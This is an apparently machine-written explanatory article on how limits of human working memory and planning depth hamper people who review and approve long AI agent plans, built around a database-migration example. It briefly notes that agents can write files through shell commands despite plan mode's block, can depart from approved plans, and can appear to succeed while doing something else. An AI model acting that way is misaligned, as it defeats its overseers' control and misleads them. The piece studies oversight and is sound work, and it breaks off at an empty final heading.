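# Limits of human working memory when reviewing long multistep AI plans

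## What it means for a person to approve an agent's plan

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and sending messages. Many agents can write out the steps they intend to take. An agent plan is such a list, shown to a person before the agent acts. The reviewer is the person who reads the plan and decides whether the agent may go ahead. Companies that build agents offer plan approval as a form of human oversight that gives the reviewer a chance to catch mistakes before the agent acts on them. How likely the reviewer is to catch a mistake depends partly on the plan and partly on how much of it they can keep in mind.

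*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe how a plan is made and carried out. The user states a goal, the model interprets it and breaks it into steps, and a layer of tools carries out the steps. The user hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to pursue the goal. For example, the instruction "Move our customer database to a new provider" leaves open which records to copy, how long to keep the backups and when to shut down the old system. A decision point is any place where the agent chose one option and could have chosen another. A long plan can contain dozens of them, and a single harmless-looking line can contain several.

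### What the reviewer sees and can do

Coding agents offer the fullest plan reviews. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can switch on plan mode, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. According to Anthropic, in most sessions the agent cannot edit the source code until the developer approves the plan. On approving it, the developer can either let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second model checks its actions instead of the developer, or continue to review each edit. The developer can also send the plan back with instructions, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar screen for the coding agent Grok Build, with separate keys to approve, request changes, quit, and comment on a line or range of lines. A reviewer who is unsure about a step can keep the planning conversation open and ask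 about it. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends a plan mode in which the company's coding agent, Codex, asks the developer questions before settling on a plan.

Agents that work in a web browser tend to ask the user for less. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells the user to check that Gemini understood the prompt, the page and the user's personal information, and then click a button to start. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* covers a related product, which presents a plan whose tasks the user can confirm or decline one by one or all at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the extension's older side panel lists the websites the agent will use and the approach it will follow, and the user can approve the plan or make changes. The newer panel shows no plan. By default, the agent there works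 while automatic checks review each action. Claude Code also now ordinarily starts interactive sessions in auto mode, so a developer who wants to review a plan usually has to ask for one.

Approval also gives a person less control than it may seem to. In Grok Build, plan mode blocks the agent's editing tools, but the agent can still write to files through shell commands. An agent may also depart from its plan once it starts. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies move with a small light on and with it off. The researchers expected it to average the speeds of each fly and then average across the flies.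 The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its numbers came out close enough to pass. Anyone who had approved the expected procedure beforehand would have approved something the agent did not do, and reading the plan more carefully would not have prevented this.

### An example: moving a shop's customer database

The following example is constructed. A shop asks an agent to move its customer database to a new provider, and the agent returns a plan containing 40 decisions. Four of them matter here:

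- Decision 7 copies only those customers who have been active in the past 24 months.
- Decision 18 lets the backups of the old database expire on day 5.
- Decision 33 deletes the old database on day 7.
- Decision 38 checks unpaid invoices on day 10.

Each step is easy to defend. Dormant accounts and old backups cost money to store and add to the damage if someone steals the data. No shop wants to pay two providers for longer than it must. An invoice check makes more sense once the new system is stable.

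A customer who last dealt with the shop three years ago may still owe it money. Decision 7 leaves that customer's record in the old database. The backups are deleted on day 5 and the old database on day 7. On day 10 the invoice check finds a debt with no customer attached, and no copy of the record remains. Together, decisions 7, 18 and 33 destroy the records of every inactive customer, and decision 38 reveals the loss only after the shop can no longer repair it.

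It is hard to single out one of the four decisions as the mistake, because the fault lies in their combination and changing any one would fix it. The shop would have avoided the loss if it had copied every customer, deleted the old database after day 10, or checked the invoices before day 7. If the backups had lasted a month, it could have restored the records once it noticed.

A reviewer of this plan may be checking three different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

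**Does the plan serve the goal?** The reviewer asks whether the plan would move the database the way the shop intended. Google's instruction to check that Gemini understood the prompt addresses this question. A careful owner might therefore stop at decision 7 and ask whether the shop still needs its dormant customers' records. But the owner might equally be glad to leave them out of the new system, assuming the old records will still exist somewhere.

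To check whether each step is sound, the reviewer looks for errors such as a wrong file name, a command that will fail, or a date that makes no sense. Buttons for confirming or declining single tasks suit this check well, and so do comments on single lines.

**Are the steps sound together?** To judge this, the reviewer must compare steps that are often far apart in the plan. The fault in the database plan is of this kind, and it does not appear in any single line that a reviewer could comment on. The reviewer also can't assume that the agent has already compared the steps. Passi and Singh list missed relationships between sub-tasks among the ways agents fail while appearing to succeed.

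A reviewer can be satisfied with the goal and with each of the 40 decisions individually, and still approve the destruction of the records. Asking for permission before each action during the run is a poor substitute for checking the steps together. On day 7, the request would be to delete an old database. It would not mention decision 7, and the backups would already be gone. People who face one such request after another also tend to stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The plan is the only place where a person can see all four decisions before any of them takes effect.

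### How much a person can hold in mind

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that a person approving an agent's plan must assess each decision point as an expert in the task would and guard against unintended outcomes. At the same time, the person must follow the plan across scattered sources of information and remember the agent's goals, its current state and what it has already done. They conclude from a review of existing research that current interfaces do not support this load on working memory, but they did not measure the load themselves. Measurements of working memory come from psychology, mostly from experiments with digits, words and coloured shapes.

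Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep available and use while thinking. Psychologists have competing theories of it, but according to a survey of the field, *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, in all the main ones it has a limited capacity and combines storing information with processing it.

The most famous figure for that capacity is seven digits, which Miller (1956) gave in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* as the span of immediate memory, the longest list a person can repeat after hearing it once. Miller's more lasting contribution was to ask whether the limit applies to the number of items or to the amount of information in them. A random English word carries about three times as much information as a decimal digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people who can repeat seven digits would manage only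 two or three words. In the experiments Miller reviewed, they managed about five words, and only about nine binary digits, which carry very little information each. The limit therefore depended much more on the number of items than on the information in them.

Miller called these units chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers and uses as one unit, and people can learn to make bigger ones. Miller describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith with strings of ones and zeros. A string of eighteen is far too long to repeat back, but someone who has learned to rename each group of three as a digit from 0 to 7 has only six digits to remember. Smith's 20 participants studied such schemes for five or ten minutes, and every scheme increased the number of ones and zeros they could repeat back, though by less than Smith and Miller had expected.

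Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and put the limit lower, at about four chunks on average, within a range of three to five. Cowan defines a chunk as a group of items that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with anything else the person has in mind. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to someone who sees only letters, but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

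The estimates of seven and four differ because they come from different test conditions. In an ordinary span test, people can repeat the list to themselves, group the digits as they arrive and use patterns they already know. The score therefore reflects these aids as well as working memory capacity, and Cowan calls it a compound estimate. To isolate the capacity, Cowan relied on experiments that remove the aids. In some, participants repeat a single word aloud while the items appear, which prevents silent rehearsal. Others present too many items at once for anyone to have time to group them. Under these conditions, people remember about four chunks. Miller himself suspected that it was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" that seven appeared so often in the literature.

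Four is only an average, and span varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites results of around eight for digits, between four and five for colours, and only one or two for shaded cubes. The number of chunks does not fully predict recall either. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* discusses experiments in which people remembered less as the number of items grew, even when the number of chunks stayed the same.

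A recent experiment comes a little closer to the variety of a real plan. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, showed 61 people short series of different kinds of item and asked them to reproduce each series in order. When shown only three items, participants recalled 2.6 of them on average. When three more sets followed, making 12 items of four kinds, they recalled about 1.5 of the first three and about 3.1 of the other nine. The total, roughly 4.6 out of 12, is somewhat above Cowan's average. The items were meaningless symbols shown for a quarter of a second each, so the numbers do not transfer to sentences in a plan, but later material plausibly competes with earlier material there too.

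### Why memory matters when the plan stays on the screen

An obvious objection is that how much reviewers can remember shouldn't matter, because they can scroll up, whereas the people in these experiments could not look again.

The objection is right about the four-chunk limit. Cowan excludes evidence from any procedure that keeps the display visible during recall, because people can report what they remember, then look again and take in more. The limit therefore does not cap how many steps a reviewer can read, or rule out reviewing a plan with more than four.

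But rereading a step recovers only what is written there. To see the fault in the database plan, a reviewer has to combine four facts: the new database lacks the inactive customers, the backups end on day 5, the agent deletes the old database on day 7, and nobody looks for missing records until day 10. Rereading decision 33 shows only that the agent will delete an old database, which is normal at the end of a move. Nothing in it refers to the rule about inactive customers 26 decisions earlier, so the reviewer has to suspect a connection already to know to scroll up and check.

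Checking every combination of decisions is impractical. A plan with forty decisions has 780 pairs and 91,390 groups of four. Nearly all of these are irrelevant, and a competent reviewer will skip them, but the reviewer must already have some idea of which decisions depend on each other to know which combinations to skip.

Cowan also excludes tasks in which people must store items and work something out at the same time, since the two compete for the same capacity. In the n-back task, for example, people compare each new item with the one that appeared a fixed number of places earlier, which is difficult even when that number is three. Reviewing a plan is somewhat similar, because the reviewer must remember the results of earlier decisions while working out what the current one will do. There is also a limit on how many facts a person can combine in a single judgement, separate from the limit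 on how many they can store. Plan review is therefore easier than the laboratory tasks behind Cowan's figure because the text stays visible, but harder because it requires reasoning. Neither the estimate of four items nor that of seven can be converted directly into a safe length for a plan.

Taking notes relieves some of the strain on memory. A reviewer who writes "inactive customers exist only in the old database" beside decision 7 no longer has to remember it, and may well think of it at decision 33. But the reviewer will write that note only if they realise at decision 7 that the fact will matter later.

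## Counting what a reviewer must hold in mind at once

A reviewer will write that note only if they recognise that a later step will need it, and they can't tell this from the plan's length. Suppose an agent proposes to rename 40 photographs, one per step. A reviewer can check each new name, forget it and move on. The shop's database plan also contains 40 decisions, but the choice at decision 7 still matters at decision 38. To estimate how hard a plan is to review, one has to look at how its decisions depend on one another.

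Dependencies add to the reviewer's load because the reviewer may have to remember many earlier results and combine several of them in a single judgement. Psychologists can vary these two demands separately in the Latin square task, a puzzle on a four-by-four grid in which each of four shapes may appear only once in every row and column. The solver has to work out which shape belongs in a marked cell. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes the easiest problems as requiring only a single row or column, harder ones as requiring a row and a column together, and the hardest as requiring several rows and columns. Experimenters can also add a step, so that the solver must first work out a different cell and remember the answer.

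### How many variables enter one judgement

Relational complexity is the number of variables that a person must consider together to make one judgement. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) illustrates it with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money the diner has, it involves two variables, money and restaurant. An important occasion may justify a more expensive meal, but perhaps not for someone with little money, so the importance of the occasion becomes a third variable. Hunger becomes a fourth if it makes people spend freely unless they are very poor.

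A judgement can be complex even when everything it needs is in view. One of their examples is the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It has only nine words, but readers struggle with it because they have to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

Halford and colleagues measure a task's complexity by its most complex step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none is demanding. *Planning Following Stroke* likewise rates each Latin square puzzle by its hardest step. By this measure, the plan to rename photographs is no more complex with 40 steps than with four.

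Some judgements seem to involve three variables at once but can be made by considering two at a time. To identify them, Halford and colleagues split the information into smaller relations and check whether recombining these restores the original facts. Suppose John played tennis at the school, and both John and Mark played soccer in the park. This can be stored without loss as two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game took place. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the two lists together would wrongly imply that John did too, so person, game and place would have to be considered together.

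Checking the database plan's decisions in pairs fails in a similar way. Copying only the active customers and deleting the old database looks safe if the backups still exist. Letting the backups expire and deleting the old database looks safe if the new one contains every customer. Running the invoice check after the deletion looks safe under the same assumption. Each pair looks safe because of an assumption that another decision in the plan makes false.

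### Performance with three, four and five variables

To find the limit, researchers need problems that people cannot break into smaller ones. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Rosemary Baker and two colleagues used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and by a wider margin for carrot cake than for chocolate. This is a two-way interaction. It would be three-way if the margin were wider for carrot cake only when the cakes were iced.

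Thirty academic staff and graduate students who had experience with this kind of data looked at bar graphs of invented results and completed a written description of each interaction. The researchers tried to equalise the amount of reading, for instance by comparing one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions that together used the same number of bars. Participants were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way ones.

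According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, participants also became less confident as the problems grew more complex and made comments such as "I kept losing information". They could consult the graphs while they worked, so they were losing track of how the pieces fitted together more than of the data itself.

The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process together. They tested only a small group on one kind of problem, but an earlier survey had roughly similar results. Halford, Wilson and Phillips asked 30 experienced academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten answered two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way.

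In their 1998 survey, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction involved four variables. In the conclusion of the 2005 experiment, a four-way interaction involves four. The fault in the database plan therefore involves four variables if one counts only the decisions and five if one also counts whether the shop loses the records, so it is at or beyond the limit either way.

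In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that overloaded workers may be unable to proceed, or may simplify the task and decide wrongly. The 1998 article compares this simplification to analysing a three-factor experiment two factors at a time, which gives mostly correct results but misses any three-way interaction. A reviewer who gets stuck on the database plan might ask for help, but one who compares its decisions only in pairs could find an innocent explanation for every pair and approve the plan.

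### How firm the limit of four is

Halford and colleagues call four a soft limit, and the commentaries on their article give more reasons not to treat it as exact. Chalmers and McGonigle argued that people seldom need to consider many relations at once because they can take them one at a time. Children of about seven can put eight objects in order of size, although on Chalmers and McGonigle's reading of Halford's theory this would take an eight-way judgement, which even adults could not manage.

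Halford, Wilson and Phillips argued in reply, in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, that the load depends on each step rather than the whole task. Someone who knows that A is bigger than both B and C can put all three in order once they learn that B is bigger than C. They can then fit in the remaining objects one by one, and no step requires more than a three-way judgement. Halford and colleagues agreed that people work in small steps whenever they can, but maintained that they cannot do so when the meaning of one piece of information depends on another.

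Even then, a person who understands a problem's structure can often divide it into parts. To check whether 4/8 equals 12/24, one can work out each fraction and compare the results. Halford and colleagues point out that devising this method, or seeing why it works, still requires understanding how all four numbers are related.

Similarly, in the database plan, a reviewer could easily work out that the last copy of an inactive customer's record disappears on day 7, before the invoice check. But only a reviewer who already suspects that the decisions are connected will think to ask when the last copy disappears.

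Pascual-Leone raised a different objection, that the theory can explain away almost any awkward result by supposing that people chunked the material or divided it into steps. Halford and colleagues replied that their test of splitting and recombining restricts such explanations, but they accept that one cannot determine a task's complexity without knowing how the person performs it. This limits what anyone can learn about complexity from the plan alone, since an experienced database administrator may see one familiar operation where a shop owner sees five separate decisions.

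Grouping several variables into one unit also prevents people from reasoning about the relations among them until they separate them again. Speed, for example, combines distance and time, but someone who thinks of it only as a position on a dial has to separate the two to work out what happens when the distance grows and the time shrinks. A reviewer who thinks of decisions 18 and 33 as "cleaning up the old system" has less to keep in mind, but is no longer thinking about the two dates.

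Other commentators questioned what causes the limit. Anderson and colleagues proposed that people divide a fixed amount of mental activation among the elements of their current goal, so each added element leaves less for the others and makes errors more likely. On this account, performance should decline gradually. Cowan asked whether an apparent limit on capacity might be a limit on speed, just as a restaurant may have only as many tables as its kitchen can serve. The two explanations have different implications for how much extra time would help a reviewer, but under both, four interacting decisions would be harder to judge than two.

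People also differ in how well they combine variables. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (Hansell, Halford and colleagues, 2015) tested 787 adolescents and young adults on three relational tasks, including the Latin square. Scores on these tasks correlated at 0.48 with scores on two working memory tests, so each set accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. A reviewer who can repeat a long list of numbers is therefore not necessarily good at seeing how they interact.

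### Remembering which value belongs where

To combine several values correctly, a reviewer also has to remember what each one refers to. Psychologists use the term "binding" for a temporary link in memory between an item and its role. For example, "day 5" is an item, and its link to the expiry of the backups is a binding.

*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) tested whether longer lists impair memory for the items or for the bindings between items and their positions. In each of two experiments, 20 students saw two, four, six or eight words appear one at a time in a row of boxes. A question mark then appeared in one box. In most trials, the student had to choose the word that had been there from a set that could include other words from the list and new words. Choosing a list word from another position suggested that the student remembered the words but not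 their positions.

Students made more errors as the lists grew longer, nearly all of the increase because they chose other words from the list. They seldom chose words that weren't on the list, though they did so somewhat more often in the experiment that reused the same 16 words. Oberauer fitted two statistical models to the answers. In both, memory for positions got worse with longer lists. Memory for the words themselves showed an uncertain decline in one model and a slight improvement in the other.

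The test made position errors easy to isolate because the new words rarely resembled those on the list. When people recall a whole list in order, longer lists also lead them to leave words out or add wrong ones. Oberauer also acknowledges that long-term memory may have helped students recognise the words. The results therefore show that someone can recognise everything on a list and still be wrong about what went where, but not that people always remember the items.

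Such errors could be hard for a reviewer to notice. Suppose the shop owner remembers day 7 and day 10 from the database plan but swaps them. The invoice check now seems to come before the deletion, so the plan seems safe. Nothing appears to be missing, so the owner has little reason to scroll back.

Keeping the plan on screen lets the reviewer correct a swap but does not remove all of the load. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* (Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer, 2013) cites studies in which people had to form a mental picture of how pieces of information fit together. Performance on these tasks was closely related to ordinary working memory scores, even when all the information stayed visible.

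### Tracing a program by hand

Tracing a computer program resembles reading a plan more closely than memorising words does. The person works out what the program will do while keeping track of each variable's value. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) reports four online experiments with people who had passed a short test in the programming language Python. Participants were told not to take notes.

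The first experiment tested memory alone. Fifteen participants saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then tried to recall each variable's value. They recalled about seven on average. The average was 6.5 for variables named with letters and 7.2 for those named with common nouns, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individuals varied widely, and five of the 15 averaged nine or more with both kinds of name. No distracting task kept participants from rehearsing the pairs, which probably helps explain why the average is higher than Cowan's four chunks.

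In the second experiment, 14 people had to calculate as well as remember. They saw a program one line at a time. Each line after the first two set a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and the line disappeared once the participant had answered. On average, participants made their first mistake at about the eighth line. Crichton and colleagues estimate from this that people could keep about six values in mind while calculating, slightly fewer than in the memory test. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the two experiments had different formats.

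Swapping the values of two variables could explain 53 of the 101 errors, as if participants had remembered both numbers but attached them to the wrong names. The other 48 looked like errors of calculation. Swaps tended to occur later, with a median at the seventh line, compared with between the third and fourth lines for calculation errors. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because more variables allow more possible swaps, which makes a wrong answer more likely to match one by chance. Still, the swaps fit Oberauer's finding that people lose track of which item belongs where.

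In the third experiment, 12 participants could look at any line of a program, but each line was blurred unless they pointed at it with the mouse. Some participants mostly read line by line from the top, as a computer would. Others mostly worked on demand, starting with the final line and looking up each value when they needed it. Crichton and colleagues classified 45 per cent of the attempts as line by line and 55 per cent as on demand.

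Someone who reads line by line must remember values before knowing how the program will use them, while someone who works on demand knows what to look for but has to remember which calculation they were in the middle of. Participants who worked on demand returned more often to lines they had already seen, by an average of 1.37 extra visits per line. They mostly returned to lines that combined other values.

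Crichton and colleagues treat these returns as memory errors. They conclude that people who work on demand tend to lose their place in the calculation, while people who read line by line tend to forget the starting values. The evidence about line-by-line readers is weak, because they too returned to the calculations more often than to the starting values. A return may also be a deliberate choice to look again instead of remembering. In the fourth experiment, 14 participants read a program split into functions that they could view only one at a time, and the number of returns no longer differed significantly between the strategies.

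A reviewer can read an agent plan from the top or on demand. Reading the database plan from the top means remembering the copying rule for 31 more decisions before learning why it matters. A reviewer working on demand might start with the invoice check, ask what it needs, and go back to find out what happens to the customer records. This gives them a reason to look at decision 7, but they may lose their place while searching the rest of the plan.

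These experiments do not show how many facts a reviewer can carry through a real plan. They had 12 to 15 participants each, and the programs performed meaningless arithmetic with single digits. The steps of a real plan have meanings that should make them easier to remember, but a fact like "inactive customers exist only in the old database" is much more to remember than "x = 4".

### Counting live values in a plan

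Compilers use liveness analysis to find the stretch of a program between the point where a variable receives its value and its last use. Where many of these stretches overlap, many variables are in use at once, and the reader has many values to follow. Crichton and colleagues applied the technique to the standard library supplied with Python and found functions with up to 18 overlapping variables. They suggest using such counts to measure how complex code is for a reader, but did not test whether a higher count leads to more errors.

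The same idea can be adapted to an agent plan. A live value is something that one step fixes and a later step still depends on. The count takes four steps:

1. Write down what each decision fixes. It helps to record the consequence as well as the action, such as "inactive customers remain only in the old system" next to "copy active customers".
2. For each of these values, mark the last decision that depends on it. To find out, ask of every later decision what must exist or be true for it to work.
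3. At each decision, count the values that are still live.
4. Mark every judgement that requires three or more values together.

Three is a cautious threshold. In the 2005 experiment, people performed worse with four variables than with three, and they already knew which variables to combine. Someone reviewing a plan usually also has to work out which ones to combine.

The table gives the count for each of the four important decisions in the database plan. The last column includes the value that the current decision adds.

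| Decision | What it fixes | Last needed at | Values to hold at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Inactive customers' records remain only in the old database and its backups | Decision 38 | 1 |
| 18 | The backups last until day 5 | Decision 38 | 2 |
| 33 | The old database lasts until day 7 | Decision 38 | 3 |
| 38 | The shop looks for unpaid invoices on day 10 | Decision 38 | 4 |

The count marks two judgements. At decision 33, the reviewer must hold three values in mind to see that the deletion removes the last copy of the inactive customers' records. At decision 38, the reviewer must hold all four in mind to see that the shop will want those records after they are gone. The plan to rename photographs has no live values to carry from one step to the next, so the count marks no judgements in that plan.

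The main difficulty in reviewing the database plan is that these four live values belong in the same judgement, though the other 36 decisions may add live values of their own. Four is fewer than Crichton's participants could remember on average, so a count of live values alone might make the plan look manageable. It is therefore useful to record the number of live values and the size of each joint judgement separately. A step with ten live values may be easy to check with a few notes if the judgement needs only one of them.

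Marking dependencies also saves the reviewer from checking all of the plan's 91,390 sets of four decisions, which would take more than 250 hours at ten seconds each. Doubling the plan's length from 40 decisions to 80 would roughly quadruple the number of pairs but multiply the number of sets of four by about 17.

If the reviewer knows that only eight of the 40 decisions affect the customer records, there are only 28 pairs and 70 sets of four to check. Most people wouldn't want to check even 70 sets one by one, but the reviewer can start from a single later step, such as the invoice check, and look only at the decisions that affect what that step depends on.

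There is no established count below which a plan is safe to approve, so the numbers are more useful for comparing two versions of a plan or finding the steps where a reviewer should slow down and write things out. A low count can also be wrong, because it includes only the dependencies that someone has noticed. If whoever is counting misses that the invoice check needs the customer records, decision 7 will seem irrelevant to decision 38, and the count will omit the four-way judgement. An agent could draft the list of dependencies, but if it missed this one when it wrote the plan, it may well leave it off the list too.

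## Following a plan's consequences several steps ahead

A reviewer may still find a dependency missing from such a list by working forward through the plan and asking what each step leaves for the next. Psychologists study this kind of thinking as planning and measure planning depth, the number of future steps a person considers before choosing or judging an action.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

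Researchers usually picture planning as a search through a tree. The present situation is the root, each possible action is a branch, and each branch leads to a new situation with branches of its own. With three options at every step, the tree has 59,049 different paths after ten steps. If each of the 40 decisions in the shop's database plan had just one alternative, the agent could have written more than a trillion different plans.

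Nobody can examine every branch, so people have to choose which ones to follow. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, modelled how people do this in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions. The model gives each position a quick score by counting patterns such as partly completed lines. It then extends the most promising line of play, assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and revises the scores.

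In an example from *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023), one move scores 2.3 at first, but only 0.3 once the model accounts for the opponent's best reply. An alternative with a score of 1.8 now looks better, so the search continues from there. Deleting the shop's old database similarly looks good on day 7, when the shop stops paying two providers, but bad to anyone who looks ahead to day 10.

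*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways people also cut the search short. One is pruning, or dropping a branch as soon as it looks unpromising. This saves effort, but a line of play that starts badly may end well, and the four-in-a-row model sometimes misses a winning sequence because it prunes. People may also stop after a certain number of steps, or plan only as far as a subgoal and work out the rest when they get there.

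Any of these shortcuts could hide the fault in the database plan. An owner who considers dormant customers unimportant may stop thinking about them at decision 7. Another may look only two or three decisions beyond each step and never connect decision 7 with decision 38. A third may treat "the new database works and the old one is gone" as a subgoal, which the plan reaches on day 7. Planning to a subgoal works well when people can still change course after reaching it, but by then the shop has already lost the records.

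### How far ahead chess players look

Most of the well-known measurements of planning depth come from chess. Eluchans and colleagues report that, in the classic studies, top players looked ahead 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average, with maximum depths of 6.8 to 9.1. These figures are ambiguous because a chess "move" can mean either one player's turn or a turn by each player. Chassy and Gobet (2011) avoid this ambiguity in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* by counting plies, where one ply is a turn by one side.

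Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, gives the figures 5.4, 6.8 and 9.1 in plies, so even the largest is only four or five turns by each player. The 3.6, from a study by Saariluoma, may not be comparable with the others because Gobet reports it in "moves".

Gobet's experiment repeated one that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published in 1946. Gobet showed 48 Swiss chess players a position and gave them up to 30 minutes to choose a move while thinking aloud, without touching the pieces. The masters looked ahead an average of 5.0 plies (single moves by either side), and the weakest group looked ahead 2.9. The deepest line each master considered averaged 9.1 plies, compared with 8 for everyone else, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

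One of the weaker chess players followed a line for 23 plies, further than any master. Gobet suggests that this player could not judge the positions along the way and so did not know when to stop. Masters recognise familiar patterns of pieces, which can make further search unnecessary. Search depth alone is therefore a poor measure of how well someone has thought a problem through.

Gobet's position was also fairly easy, since a player with enough knowledge could judge it by looking at most nine plies ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players more complex positions and found that strong masters searched far more than in earlier studies, by some measures ten times as much. Eluchans and colleagues cite this study for an average depth of 13.8 moves among grandmasters.

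According to *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* (Scherbakova, Engelhard and Bahar, 2025), the study tested three players of different skill levels on three positions, so that average seems to describe one grandmaster. It also appears to be in plies, and to combine an average of about 5 on one position with 19 on another. The same person could look like a shallow or a deep planner, depending on the position. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that players adjust how deeply they search to the demands of the task.

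In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's chess experiment with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, but the results otherwise supported de Groot's view that pattern recognition matters more than the amount of search.

### What changes with practice

People who think aloud may leave out moves they considered only briefly. Van Opheusden and colleagues instead inferred planning depth from the moves people made, adjusting their model to best predict each person's choices. The model fit best when it planned four to six steps ahead, counting both players' turns. However, the later steps in such a plan are vague, and the estimate is higher than participants reported. The estimate also falls if the model stops searching once further search is unlikely to change its decision.

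The upward trend in depth is more reliable than the exact estimate. Thirty people played the game over five sessions, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session. It also rose among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Taking longer over moves did not explain the increase in either group.

Deeper planning explained less than half of the improvement in the laboratory. Players gained about 90 points on a scale of playing strength between the first and last sessions. The researchers attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, in which a player overlooks a pattern plainly on the board. A reviewer could likewise follow a plan many steps ahead and still miss something important in one of the steps.

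More time did not solve this problem in another experiment, in which 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had longer, but did not play any better. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead. The result shows that people can look further ahead without making better decisions, but it does not show that an unhurried review is useless, because even 20 seconds is very little time.

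### Whether people have a fixed planning depth

If people always looked, say, four steps ahead, we could work out which plans were too deep for them. Eluchans and colleagues tested whether they do, using puzzles on a mobile phone. Each puzzle showed a grid with several gems, and the player had 60 seconds to trace a path that collected them all without passing through the same point twice. Players could backtrack if they got stuck, but this took time and therefore lost them points.

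In some puzzles, always heading for the nearest gem was enough. In others, that strategy led to a dead end, so the player had to plan a route through several gems before setting off. The researchers measured planning depth in gems and designed puzzles that required each depth from one to eight. They recruited 160 people and analysed data from the 65 who had attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

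The researchers then compared how many gems people collected before their first backtrack with the results of eight computer planners, each of which looked a different number of gems ahead (its depth). Whatever depth a puzzle required, the planner with that depth most often gave the best match. A planner that adjusted its depth to each puzzle described people's first attempts better than any planner with a fixed depth.

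This is good evidence against a fixed limit of three or four steps, but weaker evidence against the idea that people always plan deeply. Human choices were more varied than the planners', so the researchers also tried planners that sometimes moved at random. The adjustable planner still outperformed those with fixed depths of one to seven, but it did no better than one that always looked eight gems ahead, which in these puzzles meant planning the entire route. People also solved fewer of the deeper puzzles. Because the analysis left out everyone who attempted fewer than 80 puzzles, it may have favoured skilled or motivated players.

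People seem to adjust their thinking time in a similar way. As its title indicates, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* links how long players think about a move to how much they could gain by thinking longer.

People seem to look much less far ahead when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The researchers' model of a beginner chooses each move by looking just one step ahead, checking whether the move helps the player or blocks the opponent. It judges a game as a whole by simulating about six complete matches played this way.

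In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, without playing, estimated who was likely to win. The beginner model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation between games in their average estimates, compared with 65 per cent for a model that looked about five steps ahead. In another, 302 people played some of the games once each, and the beginner model best explained their moves in 37 of 41 games. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained, models that looked further ahead did about as well as the beginner model.

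Another 314 people watched videos of other beginners playing and, when the researchers paused the video, estimated where the player should move next. This is the closest of these experiments to reviewing a plan, because the viewers were judging someone else's actions. The beginner model again matched the viewers' answers better overall than the deeper model. It did less well on games with an unusual rule, such as games where the first player to complete a line loses.

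These findings are consistent if planning depth depends on both the problem and the person's experience with it. The four-in-a-row players had practised one game many times, and people who planned too little did worse on the gem puzzles. A reviewer usually sees a plan for the first time, so the study of new games may be a better guide to a first reading than the chess studies.

It also suggests how a reviewer could read a plan to the end and still miss the fault. The beginner model simulates whole games but scores each move only by its immediate result. A shop owner who reviewed the database plan this way would reach day 10 having found each step reasonable.

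### From choosing a move to reviewing a plan

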